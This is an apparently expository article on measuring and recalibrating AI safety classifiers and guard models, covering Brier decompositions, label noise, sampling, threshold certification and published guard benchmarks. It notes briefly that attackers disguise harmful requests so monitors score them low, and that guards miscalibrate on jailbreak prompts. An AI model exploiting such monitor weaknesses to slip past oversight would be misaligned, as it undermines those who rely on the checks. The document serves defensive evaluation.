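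A local violation is more worrying. Suppose an attack disguises requests so that 100 of them score 0.01 although 10 are harmful, while 2% of the 800 requests that score 0.02 are still harmful. PAV merges the two groups and reports a rate of 2.9% for all 900. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan defend the assumption because practitioners usually dismiss falling rates as artifacts. That makes sense for rain forecasts, but attackers can disguise harmful requests to get low scores, so a falling rate may be real. Developers of safety classifiers should therefore look at the raw rates before pooling, at least for groups large enough to give meaningful rates.

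### Recalibrating on separate items

PAV can also fit noise. Suppose the six scores in the table are exactly right as probabilities. On new requests with the same scores, they would have an expected Brier score of 0.168, while the pooled rates would get 0.194. The recalibration that seemed to cut the Brier score from 0.182 to 0.111 would therefore make the classifier worse. Under the logarithmic score, the pooled rates of 0 and 1 would get an infinite penalty the first time they were wrong.

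This seems to happen with real data too, as in the Niamey forecasts. The European ensemble forecast had a Brier score of 0.266, worse than the 0.244 of a constant forecast. The PAV estimate of miscalibration was 0.066, which implies that recalibration could lower the score to 0.200. A separate forecast that statistically corrected the same ensemble lowered the score only to 0.232. Part of the difference may be due to the correction method, but with only 86 days of data, PAV could also have greatly overestimated the possible improvement.

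For this reason, *Training Negatives Still Matter After Calibrating Answerability Readouts* (2026), which uses CORP to compare classifiers, treats the PAV fit as a description of the test set and bases its main result on the Brier score on unseen data. Ferrer and Ramos instead define calibration loss as the drop in the score when a recalibration fitted on one set of items is applied to another. Cross-validation does the same with a single data set by fitting on some parts and testing on the rest. The items used for the fit must not come from the classifier's training data, where its scores may look better calibrated than they are on new requests.

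Calibration loss estimates what the developer would gain by adding this recalibration to the product. If it is negative, the developer should leave the scores alone. A small loss is ambiguous, because the scores may be well calibrated or the recalibration may be poor. *V-ECE* (2026) similarly notes that noise inflates the estimate when a developer measures calibration on the same data used to fit the recalibration map, but that on separate data a poor map can only lower it.

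If harm rises with the score, the CORP reliability on the test set is therefore too high on average, and the held-out calibration loss is too low. A developer can report the two as the ends of a rough range. If they are far apart, more labels would probably help more than a better estimator.

A recalibration with fewer parameters overfits less. Dimitriadis and Puke (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions*, recalibrate by fitting a straight line that predicts outcomes from forecasts, which lets them test whether two forecasters differ in calibration or in discrimination. They compared inflation forecasts from professionals and consumers. The overall scores often did not differ significantly and calibration was similar, but the professionals were significantly better at discrimination.

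However, a straight line may be too simple for a safety classifier. A line fitted to all of B2's scores would change a score of 0.005 to about 0.006, when the true risk is 0.02, because the few requests with high scores largely determine the slope. In their experiments, Ferrer and Ramos transform the log-probabilities, which gives small scores more influence.

### Rare harms need many labels and clean ones

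When a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the important question is whether requests with low scores are more or less than 1% harmful. This takes a lot of labels. Among the 800 requests that should score 0.02, we would expect 16 harmful ones, but a range of roughly 8 to 24 is compatible with chance. The estimated rate could therefore be anywhere from 1% to 3%, even though the developer has labelled all 10,000 requests. To measure a rate near 1% to within 0.2 percentage points, with 95% confidence, a developer needs about 9,500 labelled requests with similar scores. (Learn Then Test, a method for choosing thresholds with a guarantee, also has a minimum sample size, which the next section covers.)

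In a random sample of 1,000 requests, that group would contain only 80. Even one harmful request among them would put the observed rate above 1%. The chance of at least one is 80% if the true rate is 2%, but it is still 33% if B2's score of 0.005 is correct.

Adding more labels doesn't remove the bias caused by wrong labels. Suppose reviewers recognize every harmful request but mark 1% of the harmless ones as harmful. Among the 9,000 safest requests, 9 are harmful and reviewers wrongly mark about 90 others, so the recorded rate is 1.1% instead of 0.1%. This error of one percentage point is as large as the cost threshold.

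Every group now appears to be more than 1% harmful, so at a threshold of 0.01 flagging everything seems to be the best policy, and the measured resolution falls from 8,100 units to zero. The calibrated classifier correctly lets the 9,000 requests through, but it seems to miss 99 harmful ones at a cost of 9,801 units, while flagging the whole group seems to cost 8,901. It therefore gets a reliability penalty of about 900 units, which is larger than the penalty B2 gets for a real error when the labels are clean.

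Mislabeling harmful requests as harmless does much less damage. If reviewers overlook one harmful request in ten, a true rate of 2% is measured as 1.8%, which changes no decision made at a threshold of 0.01.

If the developer knows the share ε of harmless requests that reviewers mark as harmful, they can correct the recorded rate *r* with (*r* − ε)/(1 − ε). But they need to know ε very precisely. With a recorded rate of 1.1%, an ε of 0.8% gives a corrected rate of 0.3%, and an ε of 1.2% gives a negative one. Having a second person read every request marked harmful is more practical, since there are only about 200 in this example and half are mistakes. The second reader should not see the first label, and should ideally use a more detailed definition of harm, because two people with the same vague instructions tend to misjudge the same requests.

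### Choosing which requests to label

If the developer labeled 1,000 of the 10,000 requests at random, most would be harmless and only about 10 would be harmful. The developer could instead sample high-scoring requests more often and then correct for the oversampling. With the same 1,000 labels, it could label all 200 requests in the top two groups, 400 of the 800 in the next group, and 400 of the 9,000 in the bottom group, and would find about 83 harmful requests.

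To correct for the uneven sampling, the developer weights each labelled request by the inverse of its probability of selection. Requests in the top two groups count once, those in the third group count twice, and those in the bottom group count 22.5 times. The 400 labelled requests in the bottom group then represent 9,000, and each estimated count matches, on average, the count in the full traffic. PAV works with these weights if it uses weighted averages when it merges groups. The bias correction should still use the actual number of labels in each group, because the weights add no information.

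Unlike the earlier cost weights, which change the population, these sampling weights restore the original one. A sampling weight depends on the score, which the developer knows before anyone labels the request. Harmful and harmless requests with the same score get the same weight, so weighting doesn't change the rate of harm at each score.

The method works only if every request has some known chance of selection. A developer who audits only flagged requests can't find any misses, and weighting can't correct for their absence. Collections of reported incidents have a similar problem, because they include requests only after somebody has noticed the harm. If the incidents are typical of harmful requests, the developer can correct for the base rate, as with a balanced benchmark, but reported incidents are probably not typical of the harmful requests a classifier misses.

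Sampling high scores more often can also make the estimate worse at low thresholds. In the plan above, each harmful request found in the bottom sample counts as 22.5 misses. At a cost of 99 per miss, it adds about 2,200 units to the estimate, more than the classifier's true total cost of 1,800. The bottom sample has only about a 33% chance of containing at least one such request, so the estimate is usually far too low and sometimes far too high.

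The best way to divide the labels depends on what the developer wants to know. Survey statisticians sample each group in proportion to its size multiplied by the standard deviation of the quantity they are measuring. If the developer wants to estimate the total number of harmful requests, this rule gives the bottom group about 580 of the 1,000 labels and roughly halves the standard error compared with a random sample. If the developer wants to estimate the cost of decisions at a threshold of 0.01, the rule gives the bottom group nearly all the labels, because each miss there counts 99 times as much as a false alarm. To find out whether requests that score 0.02 are worth flagging, the developer should label those requests.

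### Reporting the uncertainty

The terms need intervals whichever method is used to estimate them. The bootstrap provides these by drawing many new samples from the labelled items, with replacement, and recomputing the terms each time. The Australian thunderstorm study, *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts*, uses it to give 95% intervals for miscalibration and discrimination. It resamples blocks of neighbouring places and days because nearby forecasts tend to be right or wrong together. The same is true of a classifier's scores when one user sends fifty variations of a prompt, so a developer should resample whole accounts.

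A simple bootstrap interval for reliability tends to be too high. Each new sample contains the noise of the original labels and adds more of its own, so the bias derived above enters twice. A better way to test whether a classifier is miscalibrated at all is to simulate outcomes as if its scores were correct. The developer randomly labels each request "harmful" with a probability equal to its score, recomputes reliability, and repeats this many times. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan simulate outcomes this way to draw bands around the diagonal of a reliability diagram.

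Whether the test detects B2's calibration error depends on the weight. With 10,000 labelled requests, B2's ordinary reliability would average about 0.000065, and about a quarter of the simulations would exceed that by chance, so the test would usually miss the error. With all the weight on a threshold of 0.01, the reliability penalty would be zero in about 98% of the simulations, because the 800 requests would rarely contain more than 8 harmful ones if their risk were really 0.005. The actual sample contains 16, which gives a penalty of 800 units. In the ordinary score, noise from the 200 highest-scoring requests hides this error, even though that noise has no effect on decisions at 0.01.

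A developer should also report how many harmful requests the test set contains, and how many of them score near or below the threshold. The calibrated classifier's estimated cost of misses at 0.01 rests on just nine of the 10,000 labelled requests. The developer can check sensitivity to labels just as easily, by marking a random 0.5% or 1% of the harmless requests as harmful, recomputing the weighted terms, and seeing whether the ranking of classifiers changes.

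## What measurements of guard models show

Published measurements of real guards usually give a calibration error and some measure of accuracy, but not Murphy's terms. In *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested nine open guards, including Meta's Llama Guard and the Allen Institute's WildGuard, on twelve public benchmarks. All nine guards classify models' replies, and six also classify users' prompts. For each item, the researchers took the guard's probabilities for "safe" and "unsafe", rescaled them to sum to 1, and compared them with the labels.

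Their version of expected calibration error (ECE) compares the guard's confidence in the label it chose with how often that label was right. This can hide errors in the predicted probability of harm. Suppose 100 requests score 0.9 and 80 are harmful, while another 100 score 0.1 and none is harmful. The guard's confidence is 90% for all 200 labels, and 180 of them are right, so the ECE is zero. But both scores overstate the frequency of harm, and a developer with a cost threshold of 0.05 would flag the second 100 requests even though none is harmful.

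Even by this lenient measure, the guards did badly. Liu and colleagues regard an error above 10% as poor, and every guard's average error was at least 10%.

| Guard and task | Average ECE | Range over benchmarks | Average ECE after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard, prompts | 28.5% | 9.0% to 68.1% | 26.3% |
| Llama Guard 3, prompts | 16.1% | 7.6% to 33.4% | 16.1% |
| WildGuard, prompts | 14.4% | 4.4% to 33.8% | 14.0% |
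| MD-Judge, replies | 11.4% | 7.7% to 17.7% | 14.5% |

The last column shows how well a single temperature, fitted for each guard on one small benchmark, XSTest, carries over to all the others. On XSTest, Llama Guard's error fell from 20.5% to 9.4%, but its average error across the prompt benchmarks hardly changed, and MD-Judge got worse.

They also tried contextual calibration, which needs no labels. It divides the probability the guard assigns to each class by the probability it assigns to that class for a blank input, then rescales. WildGuard assigns a blank prompt a 99.5% probability of being safe, so the method multiplies its odds of harm by 199 (0.995/0.005). Class weights reward this same inflation of scores. WildGuard's calibration error fell from 6.3% to 0.1% on HarmBench but rose from 33.8% to 58.7% on OpenAI's moderation set. The 0.1% is not evidence of a better guard, because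 HarmBench contains only harmful requests, which makes uncertainty and resolution both zero and means that a guard that scores everything 1 is perfectly calibrated.

Calibration also depended on the source of the text. On prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards, WildGuard had an ECE of 34.9% despite an F1 score of 92.8%. The F1 score combines the share of harmful items caught with the share of flags that are right. On replies to such prompts, WildGuard's ECE ranged from 9.2% to 37.3% depending on which of ten models wrote them. A developer who changes the model whose replies a guard checks may therefore have to recalibrate the guard.

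Recalibration can't fix some of the faults. When the researchers replaced the reply with a blank, Llama Guard 3 gave the blank a 62.9% chance of being safe after a harmless prompt and 16.4% after a harmful one. The guard was partly judging the prompt when it should have judged the reply. Recalibrating with a lookup table can't correct this, because the score doesn't show how much of it came from the prompt.

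Calibration varies among newer guards. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), LLaDA-Guard has the lowest average ECE, 8.75%. Qwen3Guard and WildGuard are among the best classifiers, but their confidence is less reliable. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) reports that training guards to answer consistently when text is reworded improves calibration about as much as temperature scaling does.

### A low calibration error with many misses

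Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, measured calibration and both kinds of error on the same items. The benchmark contains about 200 items from each of seven safety data sets. Half the items are harmful, and Hu tested whether each model would flag each one. The main comparison covers six general-purpose language models. Hu left the largest, Qwen2.5-32B, out of the ranking because it ran at mixed numerical precision.

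| Model | False alarms | Misses | ECE | Logarithmic score | Fitted temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 27.2% | 7.5% | 0.168 | 1.506 | 6.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.1% | 26.1% | 0.195 | 2.441 | 8.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 40.3% | 10.2% | 0.197 | 1.263 | 5.7 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 9.8% | 54.1% | 0.127 | 0.730 | 2.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84.8% | 7.7% | 0.368 | 1.422 | 9.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B (unranked) | 18.6% | 8.7% | 0.126 | 1.534 | 5.9 |

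OLMo-2-7B has the lowest expected calibration error (ECE) of the ranked models, but it misses more than half of the harmful items. Its ECE is low mainly because it is less confident. If a model is overconfident at every confidence level, its ECE equals its average confidence minus its accuracy. On that assumption, OLMo's average confidence would be about 80%, with 68% accuracy, and Gemma's would be about 99%, with 83% accuracy.

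When half the test set is harmful, a constant score of 0.5 gets a logarithmic score of ln 2, or 0.693, and all six models do worse than that. Since 0.693 is also the uncertainty term, each model loses more through miscalibration than it gains from resolution. The difference is 0.04 for OLMo and 1.75 for Qwen2.5-7B.

These results also depend on the wording of the prompt. When Hu swapped the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag", OLMo's false-alarm rate on a set of moral judgments rose from 3% to 73% and its miss rate fell from 80% to 2%. A recalibration table therefore applies only to the model and prompt it was built for.

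Hu ran four dedicated guards on six of the seven data sets. The guards had false-alarm rates between 4% and 19%, compared with an average of 33% for the general-purpose models, and were better calibrated on average. But Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of the harmful items, and ShieldGemma missed 50.2%, partly because its policy covers only four types of harm.

### What one temperature changes

Temperature scaling divides the log-odds of every score by a constant *T*. When *T* is above 1, it pulls all scores toward 0.5. Hu fitted one temperature per model on half of the items and tested it on the other half, over 20 random splits. ECE fell by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0, with Gemma's falling from 0.169 to 0.037. Scaling preserves the order of the scores. It also keeps different scores different, so the resolution does not change.

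Hu adds that temperature scaling leaves every decision unchanged, which is true at a threshold of 0.5 but not at a cost threshold of 0.01. Temperature scaling divides each score's log-odds by *T*. A threshold of 0.5 has log-odds of zero, so every score stays on the same side of it. A threshold of 0.01 has log-odds of −4.6, so the division moves scores across it.

| Original score | After OLMo's temperature (2.7) | After Gemma's temperature (6.2) |
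|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0.014 | 0.135 |
| 0.001 | 0.072 | 0.247 |
| 0.30 | 0.422 | 0.466 |
| 0.90 | 0.693 | 0.588 |

Scaling moves no score in the table across 0.5, but it raises the scores in the first two rows from below 0.01 to above it. A scaled score is above 0.01 whenever the original log-odds were above −4.6 × *T*. For OLMo, a developer with a threshold of 0.01 would therefore start flagging everything that originally scored more than about 4 in a million. For Gemma, the cutoff is about 4 in 10 trillion.

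The new decisions are better if the scaled scores are right, but the experiment can't show that they are right near 0.01, because each fit used about 700 items and a single constant for the whole range. The scores are also calibrated for a population that is half harmful. Suppose that 1% of real traffic is harmful, and that harmful and harmless requests otherwise look the same as in the benchmark. The base-rate correction then divides the odds by 99. With a cost ratio of 99, the developer should flag a request when its corrected odds are above 1/99, which means a benchmark score above 0.5. The rarity of harm and the cost of a miss cancel exactly, leaving the cutoff at 0.5, where temperature scaling changes no decisions. At a cost ratio of 999, the right cutoff on the benchmark scale is 0.09, and the temperature matters again.

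### The cheapest model

Neither the calibration error nor the accuracy tells a developer which model to use. Hu compares their costs with a formula that, with *b* for the base rate and costs measured in false alarms, reads

cost per item = (1 − *b*) × (false-alarm rate) + *b* × λ × (miss rate).

By this formula, Qwen2.5-32B performs best in most conditions. OLMo performs best when at most 5% of content is harmful, unless misses count much more than false alarms. Gemma performs best only when harmful content is common and misses count heavily.

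However, the comparison leaves out the option of using no classifier. At a base rate of 1% and equal costs, OLMo has a cost of 0.102 per item, while letting everything through has a cost of 0.01. OLMo is never the best choice, because it beats Qwen2.5-32B only when λ*b*/(1 − *b*) is below 0.19 and beats letting everything through only when it is above 0.21. With both trivial policies included, the lowest-cost choice depends on λ as follows.

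| Base rate | Let everything through | Qwen2.5-32B | Gemma-2-9B | Flag everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | λ below 0.2 | 0.2 to 7.2 | 7.2 to 9.7 | above 9.7 |
| 5% | below 3.9 | 3.9 to 136 | 136 to 184 | above 184 |
| 1% | below 20 | 20 to 710 | 710 to 961 | above 961 |
| 0.1% | below 204 | 204 to 7,160 | 7,160 to 9,700 | above 9,700 |

The boundary between Qwen2.5-32B and Gemma is very uncertain because their miss rates differ by only 1.2 percentage points, or about eight of the 700 harmful items. The table also uses every model's default threshold of 0.5. A developer who can change the threshold should compare whole ROC curves, which can be computed from the item-level scores Hu released.

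### How much of a bad Brier score is miscalibration

Messoudi and Mansar report both AUC and Brier scores, so their results come closer to a decomposition. They compared several classifiers with a baseline logistic regression fitted to 2,000 labelled examples from each of the test sets below. Aegis is a moderation set, and S-Labs contains prompt injections.

| Test set and classifier | AUC | Brier score | Uncertainty |
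|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis, Qwen3Guard | 0.929 | 0.239 | 0.221 |
| Aegis, regression | 0.934 | 0.096 | 0.221 |
| S-Labs, Qwen3Guard | 0.968 | 0.464 | 0.250 |
| S-Labs, regression | 0.996 | 0.041 | 0.250 |

On Aegis, Qwen3Guard and the regression rank items about equally well, but Qwen3Guard's Brier score is two and a half times as high. On both datasets, Qwen3Guard does worse than a constant forecast of the base rate. The regression had the advantage of training on the same kind of data, so these results are weak evidence of which classifier would do better on other kinds.

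Qwen3Guard's AUC of 0.968 and Brier score of 0.464 on S-Labs suggest miscalibration, and its published error rates are enough to put a lower limit on it. At one threshold, the guard lets through 91.6% of harmless prompts, and 11.3% of the prompts it lets through are harmful. The test set has 525 prompts of each kind, so about 481 harmless and 61 harmful prompts score below the threshold, and 44 harmless and 464 harmful ones score above it. Replacing every score with the share of harmful prompts on its side of the threshold, 0.113 below and 0.913 above, gives a Brier score of 0.090. A lookup table that used all of the guard's scores would do at least as well on these prompts, so resolution is at least 0.160 and reliability is at least 0.464 − 0.090 = 0.374. At least four-fifths of the guard's Brier score is therefore miscalibration that such a table could remove.

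The same calculation for Aegis gives Qwen3Guard a reliability of at least 0.117 and a resolution of at least 0.099. The regression's resolution is at least 0.125, because its reliability can't be negative. Neither these bounds nor the nearly equal AUCs show which of the two has the higher resolution. A full decomposition would, but it wouldn't show whether the remaining loss comes from a weak classifier or from ambiguous prompts, or which developers the miscalibration hurts.

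For a developer who counts a missed attack as 19 times as costly as a false alarm, the cost threshold is 0.05. At that threshold, Qwen3Guard lets through all 525 harmless prompts in S-Labs and about 469 of the 525 harmful ones. Its AUC is high only because harmless prompts usually score even lower than harmful ones. If a false alarm costs 1 unit, the misses cost 469 × 19 = 8,911, while flagging everything would cost 525. With a threshold that Messoudi and Mansar chose on separate labelled data, the same guard raises 119 false alarms and misses 13 attacks, at a cost of 366. With all the weight on 0.05, uncertainty is therefore 525, resolution is at least 159 and reliability is at least 8,545, or 16 times the uncertainty. Under the ordinary Brier score, the lower limit on reliability is only 1.5 times the uncertainty.

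### If the threshold is tuned, does calibration matter?

The developer achieved the drop from 8,911 units to 366 by moving the threshold, without recalibrating anything. This also supports an objection to measuring calibration, which is that a guard's calibration may be irrelevant if developers tune their thresholds on held-out data anyway.

A theorem in *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2025) supports the objection. If the rate of harm never falls as the score rises, the right threshold on the raw scores gives exactly the same decisions as recalibrating the scores and using the cost threshold. But the paper adds that using the raw scores saves no effort, because finding the right threshold requires the same estimate of the calibration curve. Unlike a single threshold, recalibration also works when the rate of harm falls over some range of scores.

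Tuning on a finite sample also has risks, which Messoudi and Mansar measured. They set a budget, a maximum share of harmful items among those the system lets through, and tried budgets from 5% to 50% on 47 combinations of classifier and data set. (Two of the six data sets cover search-result filtering, not safety.) They compared three ways to set the threshold. The first set it equal to the budget, treating the score as an accurate probability of harm. The second used the threshold with the fewest false alarms among those that met the budget on a labelled sample. The third was Learn Then Test, a statistical procedure from Angelopoulos and colleagues.

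| Rule | Settings with a measurable result, of 282 | Exceeded the budget | Average excess, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust the score | 250 | 42.0% | 7.09 |
| Tune on labelled data | 209 | 51.7% | 1.17 |
| Learn Then Test | 153 | 7.8% | 0.10 |

The 51.7% failure rate is less serious than it sounds because most of the overshoots were small. The tuning rule moves the threshold as far as the sample allows, so the observed rate lands just inside the budget and is about as likely to be over as under on new data. Trusting the score exceeded the budget less often but by much more, in one case by 73 percentage points on a budget of 5%. The evidence therefore somewhat favours the objection, since tuning without any safety margin still beat relying on scores of unknown calibration.

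### Learn Then Test and its minimum sample size

Learn Then Test adds the missing margin. The developer fixes a list of candidate thresholds before looking at the labelled sample, then tests them in order. For each candidate, the developer counts the *N* sampled items below it and the *K* of those that are harmful. If the true rate of harm below the threshold were exactly the budget α, the chance of seeing *K* or fewer harmful items would be

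*p* = Σ C(*N*, *k*) α^*k* (1 − α)^(*N* − *k*), summed over *k* from 0 to *K*,

where C(*N*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *N*. A small *p* is evidence that the true rate is below the budget. The procedure certifies the threshold if *p* is at most δ, which Messoudi and Mansar set to 0.10, and stops at the first failure. The chance that it certifies any threshold that breaks the budget is then at most δ.

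The minimum sample size follows from the best possible case, in which none of the *N* items is harmful. Only the first term of the sum remains, so *p* = (1 − α)^*N*. Setting this to at most δ and taking logarithms gives

*N* ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α),

where the inequality changes direction because ln(1 − α) is negative. With δ = 0.10, a budget of 10% needs at least 22 items below the threshold and a budget of 5% needs 45. A single harmful item among them raises the 45 to 77. A budget of 1% needs 230 and a budget of 0.1% needs 2,302.

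However, the procedure often fails to certify any threshold, and the system then has to flag everything. At a budget of 5%, it found a threshold for only 10 of the 47 combinations. Better classifiers make a certified threshold easier to find. At a budget of 15%, Messoudi and Mansar got one on one of six data sets with a small open model, and on all six after fine-tuning it.

This kind of budget suits a test set in which half the requests are harmful better than it suits real traffic. In the example with 10,000 requests, only 1% are harmful, so letting everything through satisfies any budget of 1% or more. The budget has to be below that base rate to force the developer to flag anything. A budget of 0.2% would work, since 0.1% of the lowest-scoring group is harmful, but it needs at least 1,151 labelled requests from that group, and there is only a 32% chance that none of them would be harmful.

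*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) describes a monitor that instead limits the miss rate, the share of harmful sequences that never trigger an alarm. The monitor kept the miss rate at the chosen level but raised many false alarms when that level was low. The miss rate seems the better target for rare harms because it doesn't depend on the base rate, as long as the harmful requests stay the same.

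### When calibration still matters

Even a perfectly tuned threshold supports only one decision. A developer who blocks requests at one score, sends them for review at another and suspends accounts at a third has to tune three thresholds, and tune them all again whenever the error costs change. A single calibrated score can be used for all three decisions.

Calibration also matters when developers use scores in other calculations. Suppose an agent takes 50 actions and each has a 0.1% chance of being harmful. Calibrated scores add up to the expected number of harmful actions, 0.05, which may be enough to justify a review of the whole session. Scores that are only in the right order can't be added this way. The same problem arises when a developer averages the scores of two guards, because the guard with the more extreme scores dominates the average even if it is less accurate.

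Tuning the threshold also requires scores that differ from one another. In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model to reason in text before it judged whether content was safe. At the default threshold, it caught 76.9% of unsafe items and falsely flagged 15.3% of safe ones. When they raised the threshold to hold false alarms to 1%, it caught 13.8%, compared with 40.0% without reasoning. Reasoning had pushed nearly all the scores close to 0 or 1, including the wrong ones. The score for one harmless input rose from 9% to 99% "unsafe" as the model reasoned.

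*When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) found a more extreme version, with 99.8% of a reasoning guard's scores at 0 or 1. For a guard without reasoning, scaling with a single temperature reduced ECE from 4.3% to 1.5%. Temperature scaling can't separate identical scores, so the reasoning guard's problem is poor resolution. Chegini and colleagues averaged the scores produced with and without reasoning, which recovered much of what each mode does well.

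### The closest thing to a cost-weighted decomposition

No published study seems to have applied a cost-weighted version of Murphy's decomposition to an AI safety classifier. Perez-Lebel and colleagues come closest. Using six pretrained hate-speech classifiers, 14 data sets and 11 cost thresholds between 0.01 and 0.99, they divided the avoidable cost of each classifier's decisions into a part due to miscalibration and a part due to grouping loss. The miscalibration part is the weighted reliability term with all the weight on one threshold.

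The calibration part predicted how much recalibrating would help, with a squared correlation of 0.88. ECE and three similar measures hardly predicted it. The comparison of B1 and B2 would lead us to expect this.

The grouping part predicted how much fine-tuning and other retraining would add after recalibration, though less well, with a squared correlation of about 0.5. For the usual measures, including AUC and the Brier score, the squared correlation was at most 0.1. Grouping loss does the most harm when a group's average risk is close to the threshold, because some of its members are then likely to be on the wrong side, and moving the threshold doesn't fix this. More elaborate recalibration didn't help much either. The simplest method, which fits a rising curve with the PAV algorithm, improved decisions more than the newer methods and was at least ten times as fast.

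The study doesn't include the resolution term or an average over thresholds, though its 11 thresholds would be enough for a rough average under any weight function that isn't too narrow. Hate speech is also a milder harm than those for which developers would choose a threshold near 0.01.

### What half-harmful test sets leave open

Hu balanced the benchmark because a model that flags everything would score well on a test set with only harmful items. As a result, several of the published figures don't carry over to deployment, since ECE, Brier scores, resolution and the share of harmful items among those let through all depend on the base rate. At the tuned threshold for Qwen3Guard on S-Labs, 3.1% of the items let through were harmful. With the same error rates in traffic that is 1% harmful, that share would be 0.03%.

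False-alarm and miss rates carry over from a benchmark to deployment if each kind of request, harmful or harmless, looks the same in both. WildGuard, one of the better guards in Hu's comparison, wrongly flagged 13.1% of harmless items and missed 10.9% of harmful ones. At those rates, in 10,000 requests with 100 harmful ones, it would catch 89 and raise about 1,300 false alarms, so 94% of its flags would be wrong. A developer would want a threshold that flags far fewer requests, but the benchmark is too small to show how the guard would perform at that threshold. The six data sets contain about 600 harmless items, so even a threshold that produced no false alarms on them could have a true false-alarm rate as high as 0.5%, or about 50 false alarms in 10,000 requests.

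The harmless items are also harder to classify than most real requests. For example, XSTest includes innocent prompts that sound dangerous, and Llama-3.1-8B flagged 97% of them. False-alarm rates in ordinary traffic are therefore probably lower, perhaps much lower, than on these benchmarks. Measuring the difference would require a labelled random sample of a developer's own traffic.
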